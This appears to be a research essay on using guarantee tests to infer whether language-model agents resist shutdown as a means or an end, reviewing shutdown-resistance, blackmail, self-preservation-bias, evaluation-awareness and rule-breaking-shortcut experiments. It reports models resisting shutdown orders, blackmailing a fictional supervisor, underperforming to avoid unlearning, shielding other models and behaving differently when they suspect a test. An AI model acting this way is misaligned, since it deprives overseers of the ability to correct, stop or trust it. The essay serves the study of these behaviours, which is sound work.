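We chose the coffee robot's utility ourselves, but nobody can look up the utility of a language model. An investigator therefore has to run the guarantee test as an experiment, by guaranteeing an outcome, telling the agent, and observing whether it acts differently. If the robot stops cutting its wire once somebody guarantees that it will keep running and tells it so, we can conclude that it cut the wire in order to keep running, even if we don't know how much it values coffee.

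### Systems that would act differently

The method works only on systems that adjust their actions to what those actions will cause. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses this property to define an agent, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

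The worked example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If we instead put the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will choose left. A mouse that turns right out of habit will still choose right, so this change lets us distinguish two mice that behaved the same before it.

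The mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made afterwards, when it can no longer respond. If we move the cheese secretly, even a hungry mouse will still go right. We can tell a person about the change, but the mouse may need many trials to learn where the cheese now is.

A thermostat on its own does not meet the definition of an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the learned policy no longer changes after training.

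A human reaching for an off switch changes what an agent's actions lead to. Suppose the coffee robot gives a probability of 0.02 to the operator pressing the button. Leaving the switch alone is worth 9.8 and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it. Then the robot sees the operator's hand move towards the button and raises the probability to 0.9. Leaving the switch alone is now worth only 1, so the robot disables it. A thermostat wouldn't react to the hand. The robot is harder to stop because it adapts to changes in what its actions lead to, which is also what lets us test its intentions.

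### Definition 13 and Theorem 14

Ward and colleagues represent an adaptive system as a policy oracle (Definition 12), a function Γ that maps each intervention on a model M to the policy the agent would follow under it. Γ(M) is the agent's policy when nobody intervenes. The model doesn't need to contain a utility variable.

Let π be Γ(M), and let M(Y ← π in W) be the model in which we guarantee each variable in Y, in its own set of settings, the value it would have had under π. Under Definition 13, the agent behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes of the variables in O in setting e if there is a set Y containing O, with e among the settings for every variable in O, such that

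Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M(Y ← π in W)),

and we can't drop any variable or setting without losing the change of policy. This is Definition 6 with an observed change of policy in place of the comparison of expected utilities.

In the basic example, where the probability of a press is 0.4, the robot disables its switch. It still does so if we guarantee that it will keep running, but only for the case where the operator doesn't press the button. If we make the guarantee only for the case where the operator does press it, the robot leaves the switch alone. From these three observations we can infer that the robot intends to keep running if the operator presses the button, which is what we calculated earlier from its utilities.

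Theorem 14 establishes that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions:

1. The agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
2. The agent follows π instead of an alternative π′ only if π is strictly better.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes of π makes no difference to an agent that follows π, since they would have come about anyway. Suppose the guarantee makes the agent switch to π′. If the agent had no subjective intention, π′ with the guarantee would be worth less than π, so the agent would have switched to a worse policy, contradicting the first assumption. For the other direction, suppose the agent has the subjective intention. Then π′ with the guarantee is worth at least as much as π. If it is worth more, an optimal agent switches, and if it is worth the same, the agent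 switches by the second assumption.

As we saw, if the coffee robot can disable its switch without penalty, guaranteeing that it will keep running makes disabling the switch and leaving it alone equally good. A robot that went on disabling the switch out of habit would have the subjective intention, but an observer would see no change in its behaviour and miss the intention.

The first assumption is much stronger. It excludes the misinformed robot, which loses utility by cutting a dead wire, and systems that change their behaviour for no good reason. Suppose we guarantee the sound of the wire snapping by playing a recording of it, and the noise crashes the robot's software. The robot no longer cuts the wire, and applying Definition 13 mechanically would lead us to conclude that it had been cutting the wire to make a noise. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition can ascribe intentions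 to a very broad range of systems, and recommend it more for systems that behave more like rational agents.

Definition 13 has no reference set, because the agent picks its own alternative. The theorem therefore holds only if the reference set in Definition 6 includes the policy the agent would switch to. Letting the agent pick helps with the robot that could have talked the operator out of pressing the button. Its manufacturer wanted to compare disabling the switch only with talking, but if we guarantee that the robot keeps running, it will do neither. It works less well for Daniel, the philanthropist, who again seems to have intended only the schools.

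### A video game and a chatbot

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard version, the player starts at the left and the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trained on this version kept running to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going to the end. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

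Neither trained program is clearly an agent by the standard of Kenton and colleagues, because its policy is frozen. The second program follows a fixed rule, roughly "go to the coin", so it moves differently when the coin is elsewhere. Ward and colleagues treat this change in movement as adaptation. They have to do the same for language models, because a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation while its replies vary with the prompt. In practice, the prompt is used both to make the intervention and to tell the model about it.

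Ward and colleagues used GPT-4 as their language model. In one conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 replied that they should call the emergency services and not try to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

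In another experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a great choice, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. GPT-4 therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, the instructions stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it.

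These are single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues counted any difference in meaning between two replies as a change of policy. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a more reliable test would run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often each kind of reply occurs.

### When the answer changes for another reason

Ward and colleagues also report a case where the method seems to fail. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so Definition 13, taken at face value, implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

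Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach anybody to make C-4. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, but naming C-4 shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, both of which its training had encouraged. They allow that the teaching may have been intentional in this second case.

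Even so, the refusal would be poor evidence for that intention, because it would have come from a change in GPT-4's priorities and not from the user's already having the knowledge. A useful control could be to have the user add "I don't know how to make C-4", which names the explosive without guaranteeing that the user has this knowledge. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name would be enough to explain the refusal. The ambulance conversation also needs a control, perhaps a remark that the user's neighbour drives an ambulance.

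### What a clean shutdown test must do

To find out whether an agent resists shutdown in order to keep running, an investigator has to guarantee that it will keep running and see whether it stops resisting. The agent must believe the guarantee and still be able to do its work. The guarantee must change only whether the agent keeps running, and must not change its goal.

The robot on the ramp shows why changing a second outcome is a problem. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.02, so that cutting the cable is only a side effect of saving time. To test this, the operator unplugs the cable so that the switch is certain to be disconnected, but walks in along the long route and leaves its door open. The long route now has no delay and is worth 10, against 9.4 for the ramp, so the robot takes the long route. The operator wrongly concludes that the robot had been using the ramp in order to cut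 the cable. With the door shut, the long route would have been worth 8, and the robot would still have used the ramp.

Changing one outcome at a time isn't always enough. When the probability of a press is 0.10, the robot gives up the ramp only if we guarantee both a disconnected switch and no delay. An investigator who finds that one guarantee has no effect should therefore test it together with others, and check that each of the others has no effect alone.

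The other three requirements matter for the basic coffee robot, which disables its switch because the operator will press the button with probability 0.4.

| Version of the test | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 6 | 9 | Resistance |
| Running guaranteed and believed | 10 | 9 | No resistance |
| Running promised, but the robot gives the promise a 0.7 chance of being true | 8.8 | 9 | Resistance |
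| No guarantee, but the wording raises the penalty for disabling to 5 | 6 | 5 | No resistance |
| Running guaranteed by a power lead too short to reach the kitchen | 0 | −1 | No resistance |

In the third row, the robot wants to stay on only for the coffee, but it keeps resisting because it doubts the promise. It would leave the switch alone only if it thought the promise was at least 75 per cent likely to be true. Continued resistance could therefore mean either that an agent has another reason to stay on or that it doubts the promise, so the investigator needs independent evidence that the agent believed what it was told.

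In the fourth row, the robot stops resisting because the message has changed what it cares about. This could easily happen with a language model if a message that promised to keep it running also sounded like a request to leave the switch alone. The investigator could catch the mistake by trying a control message with the same tone but no promise. In the last row, the robot has no reason to disable anything, because it can't make coffee either way. The investigator could detect this by checking whether the coffee gets made.

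### Suspicion of being tested

Getting a language model to believe a promise has become harder because models often suspect they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases during a safety test, six OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use.

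A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently, but it often seems to. The AI company Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

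Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

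But models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the same six OpenAI models in the safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

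Hsu and Arnesen then intervened on the models' beliefs. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose made it substantially worse. So an investigator should worry more about what the agent thinks the test is for than about whether it suspects a test.

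People rarely promise during ordinary work not to shut a model down, so such a promise is likely to make the model suspect a test. It may infer that the test is about shutdown and behave as it thinks the investigator wants. If it stops resisting shutdown, it could be because it believes the promise or because it has recognised the test. To distinguish these explanations, the control message should mention shutdown just as prominently, for example by stating that nobody has yet decided whether to stop the model.

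A robot's suspicion that it is being tested can also hide its resistance altogether. Suppose the coffee robot thinks it is in a test with probability t, and that in a test it would lose a further 10 for touching its switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 9 − 10t, which is less than 6 if t is above 0.3. A robot that puts t at 0.5 will leave its switch alone with or without a guarantee, so the investigator sees no resistance, even though the same robot will disable it in a kitchen it believes is real.

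Asking the model what it believes may not settle the question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An investigator could also have another AI model read the agent's reasoning and actions. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports, from its pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

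More realistic tests would help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having different models continue them while another model simulates their software tools' responses. An investigator could insert a guarantee into such a conversation as an ordinary maintenance notice. But inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test, and later models may recognise a test that earlier ones didn't. Current tests still provide some evidence, since OpenAI also found that models that did better in its test of respecting warnings tended to do better in real use.

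### Can behaviour reveal a goal at all?

Some critics think better experiments won't solve the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise a measure that scores a system by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. Several of their objections also apply to the guarantee test.

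One difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The coffee robot may be trying to keep running for good, or only until the coffee is ready. We can use the guarantee test to distinguish some of these goals. If we guarantee that the robot will stay on until it has served the coffee, and it then leaves its switch alone, it wasn't trying to stay on for longer. But we can always draw finer distinctions, and no finite series of guarantees will cover them all.

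I think this limits what we can call the robot's goal more than what we can learn about the robot. However we describe its goal, a particular promise either would or wouldn't stop it from cutting the wire, and an operator can act on knowing which.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where searching looks the same as wandering. Definition 13 can't distinguish the two, because the outcome under the mouse's policy is "no cheese", and guaranteeing that outcome changes nothing even if the mouse is searching. The misinformed robot raised the same problem. We could instead give the mouse some cheese and see whether it stops, but then we would be guaranteeing what we suspect it wants rather than what its policy achieves.

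Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about several agents is harder to answer. The single-decision models of Ward and colleagues treat everything outside the agent as a fixed environment with some randomness. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell unless it knows the rival's rule for choosing. An investigator faces the same difficulty with a model that suspects it is being tested. If the model leaves its off switch alone, it may have no goal of staying on, or it may expect the investigator to retrain it for touching the switch.

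## What shutdown experiments show when read as tests of intention

Several research groups have given language models a task, threatened to interrupt it with a shutdown, and then varied the conditions to see whether the models' behavior changed. Some of these variations resemble a guarantee that the task will succeed or that the model will survive, so we can read the results as rough guarantee tests. The researchers mostly wanted to know how often models resist, and none of them set out to test intention as Ward and colleagues define it, so this reading is an interpretation they might not accept.

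Many of the experiments change the model's instructions, which is different from guaranteeing an outcome. Two of the earlier coffee robots show the difference. The first gets utility only from coffee, and the second also gets 5 whenever it keeps running. Suppose an order to accept shutdown makes a robot lose some utility if it keeps running after the operator presses the button.

| Change | First robot leaves the switch | First robot disables it | Second robot leaves the switch | Second robot disables it |
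|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Order with a penalty of 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Order with a penalty of 13 | 6 | 3.8 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Coffee guaranteed, no order | 10 | 9 | 13 | 14 |

Both robots obey if the order carries enough weight, so their obedience doesn't tell us what they wanted from running. A penalty of 10 seems to separate them only because we know the penalty. A robot that wanted only coffee and put the penalty at 7 would also disable its switch, since it would score 6.2 by doing so and 6 otherwise. In the last row there is no order, and the robots act differently because they want different things.

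### Orders to accept shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. As Thorstad describes the design, each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

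With no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the instruction added that it should shut down even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

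Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, reports very different figures for Grok 4, with resistance rising from 93 to 97 per cent under a strict order to allow shutdown. The placement of the order probably explains the difference. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey when the order was in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. They call this surprising because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

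All of these orders change the goal. They lower the value of continuing to run after the shutdown message, as the penalties in the table do, and the results mostly show how much weight each model gave to the order. A model's tendency to obey could easily depend on where the order appears in the prompt, but it would be odd if a preference for continuing to run did.

Thorstad isn't surprised that models kept working when nobody had told them to accept shutdown, because they had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Thorstad also notes that when the instructions were clearer, the remaining resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. This limits what we can conclude about models in general, but it doesn't explain why Grok 4 resisted.

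Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes an update from Palisade Research, the AI safety group behind the experiments. Its researchers thought the most likely explanation was that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put completing tasks above carefully following instructions. If so, Grok 4 resembles the first coffee robot with a small penalty for disobedience. It stays on as a means of finishing its task, and gives too little weight to the order to stop. But the experiments can't confirm this, because none of the shutdown orders guaranteed that the maths would still get done.

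### Shutdown after the task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to such a guarantee in 2025. It built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each set of conditions. Its measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted the model as complying only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered its own shutdown.

| What the model was told or faced | Immediate compliance | Closest reading |
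|---|---|---|
| Shutdown message partway through the problems | 7% | No intervention |
| The same, with advance warning that it must comply | 84% | Goal changed |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over everything else | 100% | Goal changed |
| The same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | Goal changed, survival threatened |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% | Task guaranteed |

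A model also failed the strict measure if it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work before shutdown, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini resisted shutdown 93 per cent of the time.

The third row changes two things at once. Gemini had sometimes stopped responding altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the new instructions also told it to keep asking for problems. Some of the earlier failures were misunderstandings about how to comply, and would have occurred even in a model with no tendency to avoid shutdown.

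Only in the last row is the task close to guaranteed, because the model has already submitted its answers and shutting down can't undo that. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials under this condition, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials each. A model that had stayed on only to finish the maths would behave this way.

But a confused model would have behaved the same way. Moving the shutdown to the end guaranteed that the task could be finished, but it also removed the conflict between two instructions and the odd interruption in the middle of an easy quiz. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This happened in 33 per cent of the episodes where it was given no warning and failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number where it failed to comply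 despite a warning. A cleaner test would leave the interruption where it was and tell Gemini that another program would finish the problems and submit the answers. If Gemini then complied at once, we would have better evidence that it had been avoiding shutdown to get the task done.

The last row is also consistent with a weak preference for staying on. By then somebody has asked the model to shut down, so staying on would mean disobeying. The second coffee robot still disables its switch when coffee is guaranteed, because doing so is worth 14 and leaving the switch alone is worth 13. But a penalty of 3 for ignoring the operator reduces the 14 to 12.8, which is below 13, so the robot complies. The team likewise concluded that its results did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, which this environment was too noisy to measure.

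Gerson and Aditya describe a clearer case of confusion in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. In their test, a model reads that if it scores above 50 per cent on some arithmetic, its developers will make it unlearn things instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of trials, although it could get nearly everything right. The low scores look like self-preservation, but in its reasoning the model often quoted a sentence saying that the testers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and concluded that the testers wanted a low score.

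When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made further changes to clarify what the user wanted, the rate of low scores fell to 6.5 per cent in one version and 4.2 per cent in another. For o3, it fell from 31.6 per cent to zero in the combined version. The document still contained the threat to the model, so a model that was underperforming to protect itself would still have had a reason to do so. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores.

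I think that is probably right, but besides clarifying the user's wishes, the changes made the document longer and either labelled the threat as a note for developers or moved it to a list of past edits at the bottom. A model might have overlooked the threat or treated it as no longer relevant. A better control would have removed the misleading sentence and left the threat where it was.

UK AISI says that conflicting instructions and misunderstandings can explain much behaviour that looks like deliberate opposition. It adds that researchers usually find such behaviour by searching for it, which makes it hard to know how common it is in ordinary use.

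### Is a means any less worrying?

Discussing the Google DeepMind results afterwards, one of the researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the "narrow" kind, a model with a task notices that being switched off would prevent it from finishing, so it avoids shutdown. In the "general" kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it can, even if an instruction can override this. The researcher thought that instruction-following and narrow reasoning explained everything the team had seen.

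A critic replied that the narrow kind was the entire concern. Because staying on helps with so many tasks, a model that worked this out afresh in every conversation would resist shutdown in all of them, even without a lasting wish to survive.

The researcher and the critic both thought the models intended to avoid shutdown for the sake of the task, but they disagreed about how easy that intention would be to remove. The researcher thought this depended largely on whether people can choose a model's goals in each conversation. If they can, they can also tell it in plain language that some constraints come before the task. The critic thought this would work only for constraints somebody had thought to mention, and that a general instruction to respect the user's intent would not have stopped the models from avoiding shutdown. The researcher agreed that the general instruction would not have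 worked, but thought this was because the models didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation.

The coffee robot example partly supports the critic. Under an order with a penalty of 10, the robot leaves its switch alone, which is worth 6. But talking the operator out of pressing the switch is still worth 8, after the deduction of 2 we set earlier, because the penalty applies only if the switch has been pressed. So the robot persuades the operator instead of interfering with the switch. Guaranteeing coffee would remove its reason to do either.

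That argument is about what a goal-directed robot would do, and the experiments don't show current models switching from one form of resistance to another. These trials support the researcher's view that a clear order is often enough for now.

### Survival without the task

An experimenter could assure a model that it would survive shutdown. Palisade's October 2025 update includes something similar. According to Landymore, models still resisted when the researchers made it clear that only the models' computer environment would be turned off.

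If the models had been resisting only to protect their own existence, this should have stopped them. Their continued resistance is less of a problem for the view that staying on was a means to finishing the maths, because a model can survive and still lose the session in which it was doing the maths. We have to treat "the model survives" and "this session keeps running" as separate variables. A coffee robot that knows it will be switched on again tomorrow still can't make coffee today if the operator presses the off switch, so it disables the switch.

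When the researchers instead told models "you will never run again", resistance became more frequent, as TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* also reports. This is consistent with an attachment to survival itself, because shutdown would have left the maths problems unfinished either way, and a model that wanted only to finish them should not have cared whether it would run again. However, the researchers suggested that the dramatic wording made models think they were in a story, in which case it changed what the models took their task to be.

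Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace Gemini had no such effect, but the team added it to an order that already produced full compliance. Any small attachment to survival would have shown up in the results only if it outweighed that order. Adding the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance would have been more informative, because compliance could have risen or fallen.

### A replacement that will do the job

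Another way to guarantee a task is to promise that someone else will do it. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic came close to this in a 2025 experiment. In Thorstad's account, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In one version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had the same goals as they did. Most models still used blackmail. They seemed to behave like the second coffee robot, which resists shutdown even when a neighbour has promised the coffee.

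Lynch and colleagues were more cautious, because they could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up. They suspected a combination. Some models didn't seem to think about the replacement in detail, and reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. Some wrote directly that self-preservation was critical, and some invented rules that permitted it.

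Doubt about the replacement is enough alone to spoil the test, as it was when the coffee robot didn't fully believe a promise. So the experiment is consistent with survival being an end, but doesn't show that it is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reaches a similar conclusion about self-preservation in general. It rates the property "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of how likely the property is.

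In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave each of 23 models the benchmark scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should replace the older one. The newer system always had the higher average score, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged the same case twice, once in the role of the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The cases involved no blackmail or unfinished tasks.

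The test measures how often a model recommends keeping the old system when the model is the old system, but replacing it when the model is the new one. A model that looks only at the scores should never do this. Thirteen of the 23 models did it in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 cases. The rates ran from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning.

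Each case nearly guarantees that the task will be done, because the replacement is at least as good at the job on average. A model that wanted only the job done would have little reason to prefer itself. However, models often cited switching costs or operational risks that were not in the prompt when they played the old system, and dismissed them when they played the new one.

The main difficulty is that the models may reverse their verdicts because they are playing a part, as a lawyer can argue for a client without sharing the client's goals. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral role, in which the model compares two systems it has no connection with, and found that its verdicts generally agreed with those the model gave as the candidate. In models with high reversal rates, the verdicts given as the system in use were the ones that differed. This suggests that the models were not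 arguing equally hard for both sides. But when the difference in scores was small, the neutral judge in their example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, mostly favored keeping the old system. About half the cases had a difference of less than 2 points, and reversals were most common there, so some reversals must have come from the model favoring replacement too strongly when it was the candidate.

Asking a model to speak for a system other than itself would help to settle this. If its recommendation still changed depending on which system it spoke for, we would have found that it argues for whichever system it represents, rather than out of concern for its own survival.

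Migliarini and colleagues also added sentences to the prompt for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, one that answers directly and one that reasons before answering.

| Added to the prompt | Reversals, direct version | Reversals, reasoning version | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% | No intervention |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | A kind of survival guaranteed |
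| The company's interests come before the model's | 48.3% | 27.4% | Goal changed |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% | Goal changed |

The continuity sentence in the second row is the closest these studies come to promising that part of the model will survive. It made a small difference to the direct version. The drop for the reasoning version looks larger, but that version's rate with nothing added had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across runs, so a fall of 16.5 points is not strong evidence of an effect. The sentence may also have made the upgrade look safer, since an adjusted version of a familiar system should bring fewer surprises.

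A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by its own successor in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude had the stronger results. The researchers can't tell whether this preference comes from deliberate tuning or from what the models have learned about product families, and they say their measure doesn't reveal underlying motives.

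### When staying on stops being useful

The experiments so far have mostly used strange situations, but *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used seven tasks that resemble ordinary office computing, such as finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts kept a machine or a process running past its planned end. Others took money or computing time that belonged to someone else, so only part of the study is about shutdown.

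Ten models attempted each task in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 trials. They took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

Two of the versions allow a comparison close to a guarantee test. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped with the task in only one. Models took the useful shortcut in 8.1 per cent of trials and the useless one in 0.5 per cent, or about 17 and 1 out of 210. If they had wanted the extra running time or the money for its own sake, the useless shortcut should still have attracted them. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that models take such steps as a means. But using a permitted shortcut isn't resistance, and the counts are small.

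The largest effect came when the researchers did the opposite of guaranteeing the task and blocked the approved procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut would work. The rate rose from 4 out of 210 to 37. Similarly, the coffee robot disables its switch once an operator becomes likely enough to press the button. Its goal hasn't changed, but it can no longer rely on getting coffee if it leaves the switch alone.

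Confusion about the rules doesn't explain most of these cases. According to a review of the records, the model took a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of the 86. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that set out the limits, though we don't know that it understood what it had read. In a follow-up on the Gemini models with the procedure blocked, 13 of 18 trials ended in a shortcut. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when they gave the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

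The last of these changes gave the models an acceptable alternative to the shortcut, without guaranteeing that they could complete the task or repeating the rule. A model that took the shortcut only because it saw no other way to respond to a blocked task wasn't very committed to it.

Adding a threat to the model's existence made no measurable difference, with 3 cases out of 210 when the threat was present and 4 when it was absent. This fits the view that the models did not seek survival for its own sake, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their benchmark records behaviour, not hidden goals. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

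Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which self-preserving sabotage fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance. This changes the goal by making success worth less, and the first coffee robot would respond in the same way. If coffee were worth 2 instead of 10, it would leave the switch alone, because that would be worth 1.2 and disabling the switch would be worth 1.

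But Fortune also reports experiments by Dawn Song and colleagues in which models protected other models from shutdown, although the prompts didn't emphasise any goal. Neither the goal of finishing an assigned task nor the goal of ensuring their own survival obviously explains this. To learn what the models intended, we would have to guarantee the other model's survival and, separately, whatever they might have expected to gain from it.

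### Interrupting ordinary work

The most extensive recent evidence comes from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

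The experiments covered seven models and 150 recordings, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, or 63,000 tests in all. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. The non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent, while the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.

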